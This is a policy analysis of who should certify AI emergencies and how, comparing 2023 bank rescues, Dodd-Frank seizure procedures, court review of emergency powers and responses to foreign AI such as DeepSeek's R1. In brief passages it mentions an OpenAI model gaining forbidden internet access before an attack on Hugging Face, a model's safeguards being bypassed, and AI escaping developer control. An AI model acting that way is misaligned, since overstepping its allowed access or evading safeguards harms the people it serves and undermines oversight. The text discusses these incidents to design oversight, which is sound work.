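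The FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six grounds for using the exception. Without it, they argued, withdrawals would spread, banks would run short of cash, lending would shrink, businesses would miss payrolls, investors would lose confidence in banks, and the wider economy would suffer. If withdrawals had not spread, most of the other grounds would have been much weaker, so the six were not independent pieces of evidence. An AI certifier given a long list of reasons should check whether they depend on each other in the same way.

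Treasury staff also did their own analysis, partly from bank filings that were ten weeks old. They met asset managers and a venture capital trade association, whose members' companies had money in the bank. These people knew a lot about the likely damage, but some stood to gain from a rescue.

On Sunday New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, the country's 29th largest. The FDIC's board opened its meeting at 5:03 p.m. (FDIC, 2023). *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (Tetrick, 2023), the staff memorandum recommending the exception, is dated the same day. Both boards voted unanimously, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen agreed. Lichtenberg (2023) reported the decision at 6:41 p.m., 98 minutes after the FDIC meeting began. The formal steps could go this fast because staff had been preparing the case all weekend.

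The FDIC moved all deposits at the two banks into temporary banks that it ran. It did not protect shareholders or certain unsecured debtholders. The Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending program the same day, and outstanding loans under the program had reached about $74 billion by April 19, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*.

The FDIC first estimated that the guarantee would cost its fund $15.8 billion, then raised the estimate to $16.7 billion. It charged the cost to 110 banks with more than $5 billion each in uninsured deposits. The FDIC's board had supported the rescue unanimously but split 3–2 on proposing the charge (Meade, *FDIC Proposes Special Deposit Insurance Assessment After Systemic Risk Exception*).

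In the alarm-level rule, $16.7 billion would be the wrong figure for *C*, the cost of the measure, because the guarantee mostly moved that loss from uninsured depositors to other banks. The main cost to society is the extra risk that banks and depositors may take because they expect another rescue. Withdrawing an AI model imposes a more direct cost, because customers lose the use of it.

### What the audits established

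GAO published a first review within seven weeks of the decision and the full audit in January 2025, 22 months after the decision. In the audit, GAO concluded that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. But it could not separate the guarantee's effect from that of the Federal Reserve's lending program, or know what would have happened without either.

Some of the evidence was less alarming than the decision might suggest. Overall financial conditions stayed looser than their average since 1971, and expected stock market volatility rose less than it had several times in 2022. Either the rescue worked quickly or the danger was smaller than officials feared. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two bank failures posed little risk in isolation and that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*,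 objects on legal grounds that Congress had not wanted agencies to create such broad guarantees without its approval.

A successful AI order would leave the same uncertainty. If officials withdraw a model and no attack follows, nobody can prove that one was coming. An auditor should therefore judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

The uncertainty also limits how much proof a law can require beforehand. An earlier House bill, reproduced in a U.S. congressional committee report, would have required that the rescue "can be shown to" avoid the harm, where current law uses "would." GAO could not show this even with 22 months and access to the agencies' records, so an AI law with that wording would block almost every order. The bill would also have required the secretary to document the data and analysis behind a determination, which is more realistic.

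In July 2026 Congress strengthened the review by widening GAO's audit and giving the failed bank's regulator 90 days to report to Congress, including on its own shortcomings (Haas, Aguggia et al., 2026, *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*). The version the House passed in December 2025, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, called for one GAO report within 60 days and another 180 days later. Two reports would suit AI orders well because the first could appear while officials still had time to change course, and the second could use evidence that takes longer to gather.

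### Seizing a company under the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a separate process, called orderly liquidation, for financial companies whose collapse could endanger the financial system. The FDIC takes over the company and winds it up, shareholders and creditors bear the losses, and the managers responsible lose their jobs. Orderly liquidation is much more coercive than guaranteeing deposits, so it is a closer parallel to an order against an AI developer.

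The Federal Reserve Board must recommend the seizure by a two-thirds vote. A second body with relevant expertise must agree. This is usually the FDIC, but it is the Securities and Exchange Commission for brokers and the director of the Federal Insurance Office for insurers. The Treasury secretary must then consult the president and make the seven findings listed in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*. Most of these findings would carry over to AI.

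| Finding about a financial company | Possible finding about an AI model |
|---|---|
| The company is in default or in danger of it | The model has a dangerous ability and its safeguards have failed |
| Its failure, handled under ordinary law, would seriously harm financial stability | Ordinary law would not prevent severe harm |
| No viable private alternative can prevent the default | The developer cannot or will not fix the problem in time |
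| The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate | The burden on the developer and its customers is proportionate |
| Seizure would avoid or reduce the harm, considering its cost and any added risk-taking | The order would reduce the harm, even if similar models remain available |
| A regulator has ordered the company to convert certain debt | No equivalent |
| The company meets the legal definition of a financial company | The law covers the model |

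The finding about private alternatives would have been useful in both AI cases of 2026. In June, officials and a source close to Anthropic disagreed about whether the company had refused to fix the problem with Fable 5. Requiring the finding would have made officials record what they asked for and how the company answered. In July, OpenAI was already shutting down its test runs when it came forward, so the secretary probably could not have made the finding.

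If the company's board consents to the seizure, the FDIC takes over without a court hearing. Otherwise the secretary files a sealed petition in the federal district court in Washington, and the company gets notice and a confidential hearing under section 5382. If the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the petition is granted automatically.

The judge can review only two of the seven findings: whether the company is a financial company and whether it is in default or in danger of default. The judge can reject the secretary's view on these only if it is "arbitrary and capricious." Under this procedure, no court reviews the main reason for seizing the company, the claim that its failure would endanger the financial system. A company that loses can appeal within 30 days, but no court can pause the takeover during the appeal. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in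 prison.

These rules give a company little protection from seizure, which is very hard to undo. The justification is that news of a planned seizure could start the panic officials want to prevent, and the company could collapse before a slow hearing ended. Suspending an AI model for a few weeks is much easier to reverse, so a 24-hour deadline that favors the government would be easier to defend for a suspension order.

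A 24-hour court review like the one in Dodd-Frank could improve on the FRONTIER Act, which allows only constitutional claims until an order is final. Within a day, a judge could check that the law covers the model and that the test results the secretary cites exist. The order could take effect during the review. However, regulators did not use the Dodd-Frank process in the March 2023 bank failures, so that episode offers no evidence of how much a judge can usefully examine in 24 hours.

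### The Oversight Council and MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act also created a slower procedure for companies that are not in trouble yet. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can designate a nonbank company for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress or activities could threaten financial stability.

The council moved the insurer MetLife to the last stage of its review in July 2013 and designated it about 17 months later, in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, threw out the designation. She ruled that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress, and that it had failed to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

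The council lost largely because, despite 17 months of work, it had not addressed two of the quantities in the alarm-level rule, the probability of the threat and the cost of the measure. An AI law should require the secretary to include estimates of both when issuing an order meant to last, because a court may ask for them anyway.

The council's guidance has also kept changing. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* notes that the previous three administrations alternately made designation harder and easier, and that the current one plans to review the latest version, from 2023. If Congress wants its criteria to survive a change of president, it needs to put them in the statute.

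Slow designation would suit deciding which developers should have permanent outside monitoring. It would be useless for stopping a dangerous release next week, but the monitoring could supply the data for a fast decision later.

### How much the safeguards add

The bodies that must agree to a bank rescue have partly different interests. The FDIC has to protect its insurance fund, the Federal Reserve is responsible for financial stability, and the Treasury secretary answers to the president.

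In March 2023 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were less independent than this suggests. The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC was the main federal supervisor of Signature. GAO's first review found that both agencies had known about problems at the banks and failed to escalate them in time, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Each agency therefore had its own reasons for wanting the damage contained. They also shared much of the same data, and the FDIC's lawyers revised their materials after showing them to Treasury staff and other regulators. The unanimous votes are therefore weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be.

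Even so, a joint decision requires each body to sign written reasons, and it prevents one official from acting on a whim. The June export-control letter required no such agreement. Whether AI orders should need several signatures also depends on who is qualified to sign.

The Federal Reserve's emergency lending suggests that a list of required findings would not slow officials down in a crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act put more conditions on that power than on the systemic risk exception, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the Federal Reserve still responded aggressively to COVID-19 and set up its new program in 2023. The Federal Reserve's staff knew the conditions in advance and could document how the program met them.

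### What has a counterpart in AI

Bank regulators started that weekend with years of reports on each bank, examiners who knew its managers, and authority to ask for new figures at once. No government body has comparable access to AI developers. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that close outside examination is possible, but Anthropic invited METR in and decided what METR could publish. The auditors in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to having a bank examiner's access, at least for the largest developers.

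Access alone would not be enough. Examiners also need a duty to act on what they find. The FDIC had repeatedly identified weaknesses in how Signature Bank managed its cash since 2018, but the bank still failed in 2023. OpenAI's staff likewise saw forbidden internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Taking over a failed bank has a partial counterpart in AI. The FDIC has long experience of taking over a bank on a Friday and giving customers their money on Monday. A developer can take a model offline within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but that does not help once someone has copied the weights. A bank takeover also has a clear starting point, when a regulator formally closes the bank, and an AI law would have to define one, such as a confirmed theft of the weights.

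Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss, has only a weak counterpart in AI emergencies. An emergency order costs a developer money, so the developer has a reason to avoid danger, or to hide it. Moral hazard would return if the government compensated developers for withdrawn models or paid to clean up after their accidents.

Congress could charge frontier developers for the cost of emergency testing and response, as the FDIC charges banks. In 2023, the FDIC charged surviving banks for losses from two failed banks, though the surviving banks had no say in how those two were run. A fee that rose with the weaknesses auditors found in each developer's safeguards would be fairer, and would give developers a reason to fix those weaknesses before an emergency.

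## Deciding who certifies the emergency

A bank rescue needs the agreement of two boards and a cabinet secretary, but a single official can act on AI alone. The president can declare a national emergency without anyone else's agreement, and in June the commerce secretary took two models offline with a letter. Congress could choose a different certifier, and the main candidates have different strengths.

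| Certifier | Speed | Technical competence | Access to evidence | Independence from industry | Resistance to political misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Hours | Low without advisers | All government secrets, few company records | Weak if developers are donors or suppliers | Low |
| Cabinet secretary | Hours to days | Fair, if the department tests models | Some of each | Mixed | Low, since the president can fire a secretary |
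| Intelligence director or task force | Hours to days | Good on hacking, weaker elsewhere | Strong on secrets, voluntary from companies | Mixed | Low |
| Independent technical body | A day or more | High, if well funded | Good, if the law grants it | Depends on hiring and funding | Fairly high, if its members have secure terms |
| Several bodies together | Days, or hours with preparation | Depends on the members | Broad | Better than one body's | Fairly high |
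| Congress | Weeks or longer | Low | Can subpoena companies and get secret briefings | Mixed | High against a president, lower against a party |
| Private verifier | Days | High | Strong on company records, weak on secrets | Low, if the developer pays | Fairly high |

Health law also relies on single decision-makers, the health secretary in the United States and the director-general at the World Health Organization. Neither can use an emergency finding to shut down a company's product, but the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary that power over AI models. The secretary's department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can provide technical advice, but the department also promotes American business.

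Congress is poorly suited to deciding quickly whether an emergency exists, and better placed to write the criteria in advance. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law, so it cannot let one chamber or a committee veto an emergency order. Its record of reviewing emergencies is also weak. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue. Glass (2025), in *Partisan Emergencies*, calculates that Congress should have met for this purpose more than 90 times, yet before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency.

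### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reported that it would answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

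The charter the Force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the Force had asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Wasinger and Yang write in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026) that the Force's recommendations will reportedly cover how Washington should respond to AI incidents. The Force could therefore propose who should certify an emergency, or take on that role itself.

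The Force would be quick because its members can reach the president the same day. Clayton also has access to intelligence on foreign theft and hacking. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that an executive order in June directed the NSA to run classified benchmarks to decide which models need government scrutiny. But developers submit their models voluntarily, and the NSA knows much more about hacking than about biology.

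The Force's main weakness as a certifier is that Trump chose its leaders and it reports to his chief of staff. If he wanted to declare an emergency, they would have little reason to resist. Its determination would add expertise to the president's judgment but little independence.

### Conflicts of interest

Developers have reasons to shape the evidence about their own models and to report each other. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models. A competitor's warning can still be correct, so a certifier should not dismiss it. The certifier should require anyone who reports a danger to disclose their financial interests.

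The government is also a customer of AI companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI in the National* (2026) records that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. As the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Michael would be judging some of his own department's suppliers. Officials could be too lenient because withdrawing a model would disrupt their own work, or too harsh on a supplier that refuses their terms, as Anthropic did in February.

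The heise online article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the US Tech Force, a program that lets nearly 30 companies place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each. Most of those companies have donated directly or indirectly to Trump, according to the article. The program brings in skills the government lacks, but nobody should help certify an emergency involving a recent employer or its competitor.

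Clayton may also let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could usefully agree on how to run tests, but if it also certified emergencies, companies would be voting on whether to take a competitor's product off the market.

Private verifiers have a simpler conflict, because the developer pays them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose their own auditors, and an auditor that reported an imminent risk might lose the client. The bill has some protections. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the auditors' independence from the industry, and auditors could not make material misrepresentations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the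 Commerce Department would know who owns each auditor. It would be safer for the department to assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers.

Even with those changes, a verifier would be better at warning of an emergency than at certifying one. It can see a company's records at any time, but usually not the government's intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model. Courts are also wary of letting private companies exercise government power, and the FRONTIER Act sensibly leaves the decision to the secretary.

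### Separating the finding from the decision

Certifying an emergency involves two judgments. The first is factual: whether a model has a dangerous ability, whether its safeguards have failed, and how likely serious harm is. The second is whether the danger justifies the burdens an order would impose. Testers can answer the factual questions better than politicians, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

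Separating the certification from the order makes it harder for an official who wants an order to adjust the evidence to justify it. It also leaves a dated record, which would have shown what the government's own testers concluded before the June order.

Congress already separates findings from decisions in trade law. Under one statute, the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, must investigate, hold public hearings and report its findings before the president can impose certain tariffs. Another statute requires the commerce secretary to investigate whether imports threaten national security. The commission's finding is a stronger check, because it is easier for the president to pressure a cabinet member than an independent agency.

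Emergency powers have let presidents skip these steps. In April 2025, President Trump used an emergency law to raise a new tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% in less than a week, and to 125% the next day. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts contrasted these increases with the investigations that ordinary tariff laws require, in a part of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion that only two other justices joined.

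One good objection to a separate technical body is delay. Trade investigations usually take months, and a body that could block every order might still be testing a model when an attack began. The law could let officials impose a hold of a day or two without the body's finding, but require one for anything longer.

The other objection is that the body may be captured. Developers could hire its staff or control their access to models, and a president could appoint loyalists. Fixed terms, limits on later jobs in the industry, and a legal right to examine models would help, but none is a complete defense, especially if the body needs specialists whom AI companies can pay far more.

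Requiring several bodies to agree reduces the damage if one of them is captured, but it also blocks some justified orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body would approve 90% of justified orders and 20% of unjustified ones.

| Rule | Justified orders approved | Unjustified orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 20% |
| Any two of three must agree | 97% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 73% | Under 1% |

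These figures hold only if the three bodies make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same company's test results, the benefit is smaller.

### Does broad agreement make emergency action legitimate?

In "Emergency Powers for Good," the Berkeley law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos propose agreement across party lines as a different protection against misuse. Some emergency measures permanently change how things worked before a crisis, which goes beyond the necessary and proportionate response that emergency law normally allows. Chachko and Linos would let courts accept such measures if they have broad support across parties and institutions and do not fall hardest on vulnerable groups. There must still be a severe crisis, a clear procedure and a time limit.

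Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, attack this proposal on behalf of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns to limit emergency powers. They argue that crises create a false consensus, because frightened people accept measures they would otherwise reject and critics fear looking unpatriotic. A permanent change would outlast the agreement that justified it. They also think the standard is too flexible. Chachko and Linos approve of President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 because leaders of both parties supported it, but many Republicans opposed it, and the Senate had voted down a rescue bill. Schmidt and Kimbrell argue that, under the Constitution, Congress shows consensus by passing a law.

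In reply, Chachko and Linos point out in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that President Biden's student loan forgiveness and President Trump's border wall both fail their test. They agree that fear can produce artificial consensus, but say that time limits and the rule protecting vulnerable groups guard against this. They also describe bipartisan support as only one consideration in a measure's favor for courts to weigh.

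False consensus is an especially serious worry for AI. Leaders of both parties might agree only because they had all seen the same classified briefing, which could be wrong. Time limits would help more than the rule protecting vulnerable groups, which would not prevent this mistake because an order based on a bad test could burden every customer equally.

A two-week restriction on one model does not permanently change anything, so the ordinary test of necessity and proportionality suits it better than a requirement for cross-party support. Such support would matter more for an industry-wide pause lasting many months, because that is largely a political choice. It should be required in addition to the technical finding.

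### How far courts check an emergency

Glass separates three questions that a court could ask about an emergency: whether it exists, whether the law and the Constitution allow the response, and whether the emergency is a pretext. Judges often answer the second question but usually avoid the other two.

In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), opponents of the border wall argued that there was no real emergency at the border. A federal district court in Washington refused to decide, calling this "a quintessential political question." The court reasoned that the declaration concerned national security and foreign policy, that Congress had given no guidance on how dire a situation must be, and that setting a standard would require the court to make policy. Glass notes that the Supreme Court has never considered a challenge to the meaning of "national emergency" in the National Emergencies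 Act.

Congress could supply the missing guidance, and more precise criteria would make court review more practical. A judge may have no way to determine whether AI is a "national emergency," but can check whether someone stole a model's weights or whether two teams reproduced a test result.

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. It reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. President Trump had claimed the power to impose tariffs after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits. The Court did not decide whether either was a real emergency.

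Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of vast economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of the opinion is not binding, because the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Roberts rejected any exception to the doctrine for emergency laws and quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies."

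The ruling would not necessarily prevent a president from using the same law against an AI company. The law's text does not mention tariffs, but it does include the power to "block" or "prohibit" certain transactions. The threat must still come largely from abroad. A developer could also argue that its model's answers are "informational materials," which the law exempts. Courts stopped President Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok because of that exemption, as Chachko recalls in Notice & Comment's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*.

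Chachko also proposes a rule she calls authority-matching. When a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, courts should ask whether a more specific law normally covers the subject. If one does, they should presume that the president must follow it. If Congress passed a detailed law on dangerous AI models, this rule would discourage presidents from declaring an emergency to avoid that law's conditions.

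Even a successful lawsuit can come too late. Lower courts let the tariffs continue during the appeals, so the first ones lasted about a year, and the government expects to refund roughly $166 billion. Refunds can undo part of that damage, but a court that took a year to rule on an order like the one in June could not restore the weeks customers had lost.

Glass and the Cato Institute also want judges to examine the facts behind an emergency. The Cato article points out that courts routinely check whether the facts a law requires are present, and argues that they should do the same for emergency laws. An article in Lawfare suggests that courts may need to apply closer review. The case for deferring to the president is that judges have less expertise and presidents need flexibility in a crisis. A technical body's finding would partly answer this, because the judge could examine its work without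 having to test the model.

### One arrangement, hour by hour

Suppose an outside company reports a way past the safeguards of a widely used model that can write cyberattacks. Suppose also that Congress has created a technical body with a legal right to test models, and that an emergency order requires that body's finding and the signatures of the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

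| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The company sends the body its evidence and discloses any financial interest in the developer or its competitors. The body alerts the developer and tells it to preserve its records. |
| Hour 3 | The developer provides the model, with and without safeguards, and its earlier test results. |
| Hours 3 to 20 | Two teams separately try to repeat the result. They also make the same requests to weaker public models. |
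| Hour 20 | The developer states in writing whether it can fix the flaw, and by when. |
| Hour 24 | The body votes on a finding that includes a range for the probability of harm and any dissents. |
| Hour 30 | Each official signs or refuses, with written reasons. |
| Hour 31 | The order takes effect. It blocks the model's hacking functions for unapproved users and lasts 14 days. |
| Hour 36 | Congressional leaders of both parties and the relevant committees receive the order, the finding and the dissents. |
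| Hour 55 | A judge who can see classified evidence rules on whether the law covers the model, whether the cited tests exist and whether they support the restriction. |
| Day 10 | Congress holds a hearing, partly in secret if necessary. |
| Day 14 | The order ends unless the body makes a new finding from new tests and both officials sign again. No order can last more than 45 days in total unless Congress passes a law extending it. |

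If someone is already using the flaw in an attack, the two officials could impose a 48-hour hold at once. The hold would end automatically unless a finding and a full order followed.

This schedule is only slightly slower than what happened in June, and it adds an independent comparison with weaker models. That comparison might have stopped the June order at hour 24.

Both officials work for the president, so their signatures protect mainly against a mistake by one department. The technical finding protects against pressure from the White House. Requiring all three approvals could also block about a quarter of justified orders, based on the invented numbers above. One solution is to let the president overrule an official who refuses to sign, but not proceed without the technical finding.

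The 24-hour deadline is realistic only for some threats. Testers can often reproduce a known jailbreak within a day, even if finding it took much longer. Laboratory trials take far more than a day, so for biological risks the certifying body would need to have tested the model before the alert arrived. It would also need its own specialists on call at night and on weekends.

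## Handling an AI breakthrough in another country

A 24-hour test like the one in that schedule works only if the developer has to hand over its model. If the model belongs to a company in China, the United States cannot demand a copy, question the staff or order anyone to switch it off. But Congress wrote the main emergency statute with foreign threats in mind.

### The foreign-threat test

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. Under section 1701 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part" abroad. A substantial part need not be the larger part, so a threat that is partly domestic can qualify. The section does not specify how likely or how large the threat must be. Because a threat to the economy is enough, a president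 could cite a rival's commercial lead as well as its weapons.

The section also bars presidents from using an old declaration against a new threat. This restrains them less if they described the original threat broadly.

### Foreign AI in existing emergencies

Foreign AI has been part of a declared emergency since August 9, 2023. In Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, Biden (2023) found that "countries of concern" were making rapid advances in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI that threatened national security, and that some American investments could worsen the threat. He identified only one such country, China, including Hong Kong and Macau. He told the Treasury to ban some deals by American investors and require them to report others.

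Biden's finding sets no capability threshold and mentions no particular model or test result. It describes long-term strategies, not a sudden event. The order binds only Americans, so a Chinese developer can keep training models with money from elsewhere.

On August 3, 2026, the president continued the emergency for another year, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). Congress had already put the investment program into an ordinary statute in December 2025, which weakens the case for keeping the emergency.

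The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule implementing the statute, reports about 100 notifications of semiconductor and AI investments in the program's first 21 months. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the current rules ban investments involving AI systems only if the systems meet criteria for use or training computation. The proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. Comments are due on December 7.

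Biden also dealt with foreign AI under an emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, so he did not need a new declaration. In October 2023, he told Congress in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he was adding record-keeping and reporting rules for foreigners' use of American cloud computers, including to train large AI models that could help with hacking.

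A president could respond to a Chinese breakthrough under the emergency already declared in Executive Order 14105, because the threat it describes is broad enough to include one. Criteria that covered only new declarations would then not apply. A statute could prevent this by also applying its criteria to major new measures taken under existing emergencies.

### Judging a model from outside

Evidence about a foreign model comes from intelligence, published benchmarks or the rival's statements. Satellites can photograph a data center, and trade records may show how many chips went into it. Together, these give a rough upper limit on how much training the developer could do, but do not show what the model learned. Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. A rival government may exaggerate its progress to impress other countries, or hide it to avoid a response.

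American officials can judge a foreign model much better if they test it directly. If the developer publishes the model's weights, they can do this without anyone's permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the federal government, recommended requiring the government's AI testers to evaluate open-weight foreign models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the model is available only online, testers can still query it, but its safeguards will be on and the developer may notice the testing. If the developer has not released the model, officials have to rely on intelligence, so their evidence is likely to be weakest for unreleased models, which are also the most likely to surprise them.

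### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would have up to 10 prototype intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

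In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. Later accounts put the number as low as four. The figure of 500 was therefore at least 20 times too high, and the United States was ahead.

The 1958 forecast was about what Soviet industry could build, but the Soviet government chose to build few of its first missiles, which were cumbersome. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. Satellites began photographing the rest in August 1960.

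Officials could make the same mistake about AI by treating a rival's stock of chips as proof that it has a dangerous model. But building hundreds of missiles takes years, while a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as training ends. So waiting for proof of large-scale deployment, which would have been reasonable for missiles, could be too slow for AI.

### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

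DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, on January 20, 2025, and published its weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment," and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

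Much of the alarm was about cost. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million to train V3, the model underlying R1, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of building the model from scratch. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025, DeepSeek researchers reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost only another $294,000. These figures are compatible because they cover different things.

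R1 also didn't put China in the lead. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier and already announced its successor, o3. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, by then V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. The center belongs to a government that promotes American AI, so its results would be more convincing if testers in another country reproduced them.

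R1 was still a good reason to watch Chinese developers more closely. It showed that a Chinese company using less advanced chips could come within months of the best American models, and anyone could download the result. But an emergency declared that week because of the training cost would have relied on a figure that most people had misread.

### Slowing down or speeding up

A dangerous model developed in the United States usually leads to calls for restraint. In June the Commerce Department took two American models offline, partly because they could help hackers. When a rival country has the dangerous model, officials are more likely to want American developers to go faster. So the same finding, that a model can break into well-defended computers, could support opposite measures depending on which country has the model.

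A president can use an emergency declaration to speed up projects. On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Trump, 2025) directed agencies to use emergency powers to expedite energy projects. The order never mentions AI, but it cites the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology." It doesn't rely on IEEPA, so the threat didn't have to be foreign. Trump blamed the energy shortage mainly on the previous administration and on state and local policies.

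While promoting a new AI infrastructure project that week, Trump said, "I'm going to help a lot through emergency declarations, because we have an emergency." He also told the World Economic Forum that the United States needed to double its energy supply for AI to grow as large as he wanted and to compete with China, according to Utility Dive.

Other supporters made similar arguments. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that "we need more electricity to win the AI arms race against China," according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. The Foundation for American Innovation considered the barriers to building power plants and data centers urgent enough to justify emergency powers. It pointed out that China added a record 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American electricity generation had barely grown since 2008.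 Senate Majority Leader John Thune, in *Energy Security Is National Security*, defended the declaration by quoting a newspaper report that large areas of the country risked power shortages as data centers multiplied.

Opponents denied that there was an energy emergency. Democratic senators Kaine and Heinrich pointed out in *Kaine & Heinrich Statement Regarding Republicans’ Rubber-Stamping of Trump’s War* that the United States was producing more energy than any country ever had. In *Trump’s Set to Use Emergency Powers to Fast-track New Fossil Fuel Energy*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called it a "fake emergency" to fast-track coal and gas plants for data centers. In October 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 47 against a second attempt to end the emergency, with no Republican supporting the attempt (Brugger, 2025, *Dems decry ‘sham’ energy emergency but fail to kill it*). Trump renewed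 the emergency in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

The senators' figure is not a full answer to Thune, because it includes oil and other fuels, and a country can produce record amounts of those while its electricity grid struggles. But officials can see growing demand from data centers years ahead, and new plants take years to build, so Congress has time to pass a law about it.

The energy emergency declaration also shows how an emergency can reduce the evidence officials need. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026) describes five related Defense Production Act determinations from April that waived the findings the act normally requires before this kind of spending, including the one on cost-effectiveness.

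The case for speeding up American AI development is stronger if the rival's model is useful for attacks and a similar American model would help defenders find flaws first. A lead might also give American developers time for safety work that they would skip in a close race. But moving faster leaves less time to test safeguards, and an American model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous regardless of which country was ahead. If security at American labs is poor, the rival's spies could also steal the results.

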